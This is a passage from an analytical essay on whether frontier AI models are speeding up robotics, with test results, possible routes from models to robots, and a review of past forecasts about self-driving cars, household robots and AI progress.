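| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol | 33.1 | 53.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.1 | 57.5 |

These scores are from the humanoid test, which included two versions of each of three models. All three gained more than 20 points from one version to the next, with the same robot and tasks. Anthropic's study and Robocurve's tests on real arms also found large gains with the controls unchanged. So newer frontier models are clearly better at controlling robots in tests. Michael's observation that new releases have little effect on robotics was fair in August but out of date within weeks. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Understanding Robots that Astra's abilities had "kind of shocked people" but that it was not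 very useful yet.

It is less certain that these gains come from general improvement. If a company trains its language model on robot data, the model will get better at controlling robots for the same reason that a specialised robot model does. Ilie and colleagues write that Claude's progress up to June 2026 came from general scaling rather than special work on robotics. This is harder to judge for the later models. Zhang and colleagues didn't train Astra on robots for their experiment, but OpenAI may have included robot data in its original training. According to Huxiu, OpenAI once closed its robotics team because robot data was so expensive, and now plans to make humanoids. It therefore has a reason to train its models directly to control robots.

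Some of the gains come from changes to the controls rather than to the model. Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then let Astra adjust the speed of the arms and send several commands at once. It succeeded in all ten attempts, typically in four minutes, and the average cost per attempt fell from about $164 to $13. If the robot with the original controls had failed at a job, an observer could easily have blamed Astra for a fault in the controls.

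Robots at work haven't shown comparable gains from new AI models, since most of them don't run on frontier models. If general models commonly controlled robots, as Isola's puppeteers do, those robots would improve soon after each new model came out.

### Routes from better models to better robots

Speed is the main obstacle to having a general AI model control a robot directly. Huxiu reports that an attempt to have Astra control a four-legged robot's walking, at 50 commands a second, lasted only five seconds because the model couldn't keep up. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over robotics. It reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too big to run on a robot, so the robot would need a smaller model on board in case the internet connection failed. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually handle both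 the reasoning and the movement.

Michael thinks a division of labour is more likely at first, with the frontier model making the decisions and a robot model controlling the movements. The test results fit this well. Mythos Preview helped most on tasks the robot model had never learned, and Astra beat the robot models on new kinds of task but lost to them on precise ones. A robot that used both kinds of model could do better than one that used either alone, if the frontier model learned when not to intervene.

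Frontier models could also help researchers build better simulations. A sufficiently good model might infer how real objects behave and simulate friction and contact much more accurately, which would reduce the need for practice on real robots. Huxiu describes a first step in which a researcher, Lingxiao Guo, gave Astra recordings of a real robot, and Astra calibrated the cameras, reconstructed the scene and estimated physical properties to make a working simulation. The demonstration doesn't show that robots trained in such simulations do better in real rooms.

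Models might also learn to control robots from video. The internet has a lot of footage of people using their hands, but it doesn't record the forces or the exact movements. A frontier model might be able to fill in this missing information. At Carnegie Mellon University, Wenli Xiao's group recorded a person doing a new task and gave the video to Astra, which then did the task with a robot arm on its first attempt. Zhang and colleagues tested something similar more systematically, with 340 pairs of attempts, and found that showing Astra an example slightly different from the task lowered its overall success rate. The single success at Carnegie Mellon is therefore weak evidence that models can learn from videos in general.

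Michael's last route is for frontier models to invent better ways to train robots. In Anthropic's study, models set up their own training for simple controllers, and newer models did this better. But most models did worse this way than when they wrote an ordinary program. Tsui and colleagues suggest training robot models on the successful scripts from their experiment, so that people wouldn't have to record every example by remote control. They have not tested whether this improves the robot models. It is still conjecture that a frontier model could find a much better training method.

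All of these routes might still require a great deal of real-world data. Michael takes this objection seriously. Coding agents have become very useful in related fields, but by August they had not dramatically sped up robotics, and she thinks this may be because clever software can't replace slow data collection. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, since new simulators and training methods would take time to show up in finished robots. A better test would be to train two copies of a robot model on the same amount of real data, give only one of them simulations or examples from a frontier model, and compare them in unfamiliar homes.

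Robotics companies might also succeed without much help from frontier models. Pete Florence, the chief executive of Generalist, told Understanding Robots that he used to worry that his robots' ability to handle new situations came only from the language model inside them. He now believes it also comes from physical data. If he is right, robot models could become very capable by training on more of that data, and they would depend much less on frontier models.

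## Past forecasts based on what machines could not do

People have used machines' failures to predict future progress for decades, and many of their forecasts can now be checked. Some forecasters took a failure to mean that success was far off, but a machine succeeded within a year or two. Others treated the failures as minor and promised machines that still don't exist.

### Failures that machines soon overcame

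In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Grand Challenge, a race for self-driving vehicles across about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The team with the fastest vehicle to finish would win $1 million. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The best covered 7.4 miles, about 5% of the course, before it got stuck. DARPA ran the race again in October 2005, over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, and 22 of the 23 went further than the best had gone in 2004. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours.

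The farthest any vehicle got in the 2004 driverless desert race was 7.4 miles. That was a fair measure of how good the vehicles were, but it couldn't show how quickly they were improving, because there was no earlier race to compare it with. Cars crossed a desert by themselves within 19 months, so anyone who had concluded in 2004 that this was decades away was wrong.

Also in 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, a book about which work computers would take over. They gave a left turn through oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be hard to automate. They found it hard to imagine anyone working out the rules, because a driver has to consider so many things at once. Six years later, Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles, with people on board to take over if necessary. Waymo's taxis now make left turns with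 nobody in the driver's seat.

Levy and Murnane were right that a driver's knowledge is hard to write down as rules, but this difficulty applied to only one method of building the software. Engineers never managed to write down everything a driver knows, and instead trained much of the software on examples. Machine learning had also avoided the need for hand-written rules in computer vision.

A more recent case comes from office work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as video animation and architectural design. An agent's score is the percentage of projects it completes at least as well as a human professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The increase shows that a low score can be a poor guide to the score a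 year later. It is no reason to expect robots to improve as fast, because all the projects are done on a computer.

### Early dates for driverless cars

The 2005 race could also make people too optimistic, because a car that could cross a desert might seem only a few years away from driving in a city. In 2015 Chris Urmson, the head of Google's self-driving project, said his team was committed to making sure that his son, who would be old enough to drive in four and a half years, never got a licence. A year later, Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. Lyft's president expected driverless cars to provide most of its rides within five years, according to Understanding AI.

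*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives more examples. In 2016, Business Insider forecast 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. In 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million within a year.

A longer list of forecasts looks no better than the well-known examples, which might be unusually bad. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviewed 20 predictions about self-driving cars that he had gathered from major executives in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those has come true, even late.

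The technology kept improving. Brooks rode in Google's car on a highway in 2012, and about 12 years later Waymo had a service in San Francisco that felt much like an ordinary taxi. The executives' mistake was to think that little work remained once a car could drive itself most of the time.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, showed some of that work. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person first. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and the waiting cars blocked intersections. Any one kind of rare event hardly affects a car's average performance, but a taxi service has to handle all of them.

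### Robots for homes and disasters

The record of forecasts about general-purpose robots is longer and worse. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, confidently expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years.

Shannon may have been encouraged by a computer-controlled arm and hand he had just seen, which could pick up and stack blocks. Heinrich Ernst, his student at MIT, had built the system by 1961, as Brooks describes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Sixty-five years later, the best robot model in Zhang and colleagues' simulated tests still failed to build a tower in about a fifth of its attempts.

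In 2015 DARPA held the finals of another contest, the Robotics Challenge, for robots that could help after disasters such as the Fukushima nuclear accident. Most of the 23 robots were humanoids. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Operators guided the robots over a connection that DARPA deliberately made unreliable. Many robots fell, and videos of the falls spread widely. But three completed every task, and the winner, from the Korean institute KAIST, took less than 45 minutes. It could kneel and roll on wheels, which made it less likely to fall.

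A humanoid outran Usain Bolt 11 years after the finals, which would have surprised people who saw only the falls. People who saw only the winner might have expected humanoids to be at work within a few years, but GXO signed its commercial contract for Digit in 2024, nine years after the finals, and the job was moving containers around a warehouse.

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins think that robots learning manipulation are now about where self-driving cars were in 2015. Waymo took another 11 years to reach 11 cities, so at the same pace, robots would reach a similar stage in about 2037. The comparison is loose. Companies may be able to use robots sooner, because a robot that drops a plate is much less dangerous than a car that fails to detect a pedestrian. But housework is more varied than driving, which could slow robots down.

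Executives are still setting early dates. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid robot company who expects robots in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million robots. Even if world output kept doubling every six months from its 2025 level of 16,000, factories would have made only about 5.5 million humanoids from 2025 to the end of 2029.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote a paper in 2021, after the 2020 deadlines for self-driving cars had passed. In it, she blames four fallacies for the long history of overconfidence about AI.

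The first mistake is to assume that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. This is a good reason not to expect a robot that can fold towels to run a household soon. It also weakens the argument from failed robots, because if success at one task reveals little about a machine's other abilities, one failure shouldn't reveal much about them either.

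The second fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that whatever is easy for people will be easy for machines, which overlooks Moravec's paradox. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought. Deciding where to grip a crumpled shirt takes a person less than a second, but a robot may need hours of training data to do it well.

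She also criticises misleading names. Researchers say that a program "learns" or "understands", or name a test after a general skill when it measures only a small part of that skill. People then overestimate the program. This also happens with robots, when a company calls its test "laundry" and the robot folds only towels.

The fourth fallacy is to treat intelligence as residing only in the brain, with the body merely supplying information and carrying out orders. If intelligence depended heavily on having a body, robots' failures would suggest that the rest of AI will struggle too. But AI models without bodies have since proved major mathematical theorems, so at least some advanced reasoning doesn't require a body.

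Mitchell's own examples have dated quickly. She named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as long-promised technologies that had proved harder than people expected. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and Waymo now runs driverless taxis, so only the housekeeping robots are still missing. She had not said that the other two were far away, but a reader who used her list to predict what AI would be unable to do in 2026 would have been wrong about both.

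### Brooks's dated predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many people thought he was very pessimistic, but he now thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall.

In July, Brooks (2026) settled seven more of his 2018 predictions in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, some before they were due. Two were about robots. He had predicted that no robot would physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He has still not seen a reliable demonstration of even one such task. He had also predicted that no robot would carry a package from a van into a house before 2028, and he has seen no plausible demonstration of that either.

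The form of these predictions makes them easier to get right. In six of the seven, Brooks predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, which could be wrong only if it happened sooner. The seventh, that regular tourist flights to the edge of space would begin by 2026, was wrong. A forecaster could score well in any slow field by putting late dates on everything. But the executives disagreed with Brooks about cars, and he was right.

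His clearest problem is his prediction that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off anywhere they liked in a major city, even within a limited area, before 2032. By his own account, Waymo had a service that looked and felt like this in San Francisco eight years early. He doesn't count it, because the cars still need people. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers earn about $20 for errands such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. He also complains that the cars don't always take him to his house.

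Brooks is right that companies promised more independence than this. Remote help also costs money, which matters to a business that hopes to save money on drivers. But he has applied his standard unevenly. In July he agreed to count cars with remote helpers when judging another of his predictions, that such services would not reach 50 big American cities before 2028. Counting them did not put that prediction at risk, because Waymo was far from reaching 50 cities.

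This dispute doesn't affect Levy and Murnane's example. According to Brooks, remote staff might tell a car to stop trying to turn right and turn left instead. The car still has to make the turn by itself.

Brooks predicts that robots in regular use will still have "pathetic" dexterity compared with human hands after 2036. He thinks companies are collecting the wrong data by filming people's movements without recording touch and force. He has a financial interest, because he co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid companies for investment.

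In September 2025 Brooks used Holson's 15 chores to illustrate how far robots had to go. One was washing peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Physical Intelligence's robot did it about three months later, without force sensors. This is another case in which a list of things robots couldn't do went out of date quickly, though it doesn't refute Brooks's prediction about 2036, since the company's robots were still slow and unreliable.

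### What experts expected of laundry folding

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, and reported the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The dates below are when the researchers' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of success.

| Task | Expected date | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
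| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | About 2022 | Good results on some items, but usually slower than a person |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | About 2024 | Apparently not achieved |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets | About 2028 | A robot has beaten the human record over 100 metres |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | About 2059 | AI has solved hundreds of open problems |

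The researchers expected machines to manage the laundry about 37 years before the mathematics, but machines have done much better at the mathematics. The forecasts were too optimistic about laundry and far too pessimistic about mathematics. The forecast for the race still looks reasonable and may turn out to be too cautious. These experts misjudged which tasks would be hard, rather than simply overestimating robots or underestimating AI.

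Researchers later expected laundry folding to take longer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which 16 researchers gave a median chance of 55% that AI would fold laundry within ten years, or by 2029. That date was about seven years later than the one from the first survey in 2016. Part of the shift may come from the wording of the questions. People who give the probability of success by a fixed year tend to imply later dates than people who give the year when success reaches a fixed probability. The 2016 figure combines both kinds of answer, but the 2019 figure uses only the first. Individual answers in 2019 also ranged from 10% to 100%, so there was little consensus.

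In 2023 the 2,778 researchers in a much larger survey still expected machines to be able to do laundry within ten years (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They expected machines to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27. Those problems include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Claude's help in November 2026, three years after the survey. Nobody seems to have a robot that can wire a house, but the forecast for that isn't due until 2040.

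It is hard to say exactly when the laundry forecast will have come true, because Grace and colleagues told people to call a task feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Perhaps such a laboratory could already match a shop employee at folding shirts and trousers if it made this its main goal. But nobody had done so by 2022, and the best published results came several years later.

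These experts also mostly study machine learning, not robotics, so they may have known much less about grippers, worn-out motors or the behaviour of cloth than about the software.

### Forecasts about software

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, checked 18 months of AI forecasts in October. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

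Todd was more optimistic than most, but he still underestimated AI's progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on a programming test by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between that trend and the slower one before it.

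Todd's results for mathematics, programming, the length of tasks and company revenue include no forecast about robots. They are good evidence that people who discounted recent progress in software made a mistake, but they don't show that forecasts for robots were also too slow. Even within his own list, faster progress in capability didn't mean faster change everywhere, since Todd and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

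The leaders of AI companies made fairly accurate forecasts. Todd says that when they predicted something within six months, it usually took six to 18 months. By contrast, all 18 of the car executives' predictions on Brooks's list failed. Anyone who ignored executives because of self-driving cars would have missed the progress in software. Trusting the executives of humanoid robot companies because the leaders of AI companies were nearly right about mathematics would be just as risky.

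### Errors that work in both directions

Sceptics and enthusiasts often make the same mistake at different stages. Suppose a robot completes a chore in 1% of its attempts, and its odds of success (successes divided by failures) triple every year. METR's curve for software would give roughly this growth if the time horizon doubled about every six months.

| Year | Success rate | Gain over the previous year |
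|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | |
| 1 | 2.9% | 1.9 points |
| 3 | 21% | 13 points |
| 5 | 71% | 26 points |
| 7 | 96% | 8 points |
| 9 | 99.5% | 1 point |

A forecaster in year 1 sees a gain of 1.9 points and, assuming the same gain every year, expects the robot to take 24 more years to reach 50%, but it takes about three. In year 5, another forecaster sees a gain of 26 points and, making the same assumption, expects the robot to reach 99.9% in just over a year, but it takes more than five. The odds grow at the same pace throughout, but assuming equal yearly gains makes the first forecaster too pessimistic and the second too optimistic.

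Todd noticed a version of this mistake in his own forecasts. He had not realized that going from 2% to 4% on a test is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Real progress is less regular than in the table, and some robots might stop improving at 71%, but the pattern resembles what happened to the two groups of forecasters. The agents in the Remote Labor Index began near the bottom of such a curve, whereas self-driving cars already worked most of the time by 2015 and had the slow last part ahead of them.

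A simpler error is to treat a level of performance as a rate of progress. The forecaster in year 1 has at least looked at two results, but someone who looked only at the 7.4 miles in the desert could not have calculated a rate. Enthusiasts make the same error when they see one excellent demonstration and assume that the machine reached that level quickly. The winning robot in 2015 came from an institute that had been building humanoids for more than a decade.

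A first success can also look like a nearly finished product. Understanding AI quotes Brooks as saying he has rarely seen a technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a working robot in less than ten years. By that rule, the chores that Physical Intelligence's robots first did in late 2025 would become regular robot work in about 2035. The rule comes from a time when engineers developed most robot skills one by one. Ten years could be too long an estimate if general robot models make new skills much easier to add, but no household robot has shown this yet.

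Both sides also change the standard. Brooks points out that "self-driving" used to mean a car that needed no human help, and "flying car" used to mean something that could also drive on roads. Companies benefit when the public forgets the original promise. Sceptics can raise the standard by deciding, once a machine succeeds at a task, that the task was never important. Brooks wrote that anyone could think of another 15 or 30 chores after Holson's first 15, and Holson published a harder set a few months later. Adding harder chores is a reasonable way to keep testing robots, as long as people still count success on the first set as progress.

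### Which forecasts people remember

The 2004 race is famous largely because vehicles finished the course in 2005. If every vehicle had failed again, hardly anyone would now cite the first race as a warning against pessimism. Levy and Murnane's left turn is memorable for the same reason, since people seldom quote the examples in old books that turned out to be right. Early dates for driverless cars are memorable because they were bold and came from famous companies, whereas an executive who predicted in 2016 that it would take until 2035 probably didn't make the headlines.

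Suppose, with invented numbers, that machines failed at 100 tasks in 2004 and could do five of them two years later. A writer who collects striking reversals will find those five, and readers who don't hear about the other 95 may conclude that failures usually disappear quickly. The robot hotel story has the opposite problem, because it became famous for the robots that failed.

Lists that somebody fixed in advance, before knowing the answers, are more reliable. Brooks's 2018 list includes four abilities for robots: skilful hands, getting around almost any home, physical care for the elderly, and carrying packages to the door. By July 2026 he considered none of them close to ready. Two months later Figure tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, but the tests involved toys, towels and beds, not stairs or narrow, cluttered passages. After more than eight years, robots had at best made a start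 on one of the four. Four abilities chosen by one sceptic are too few to give a general rate.
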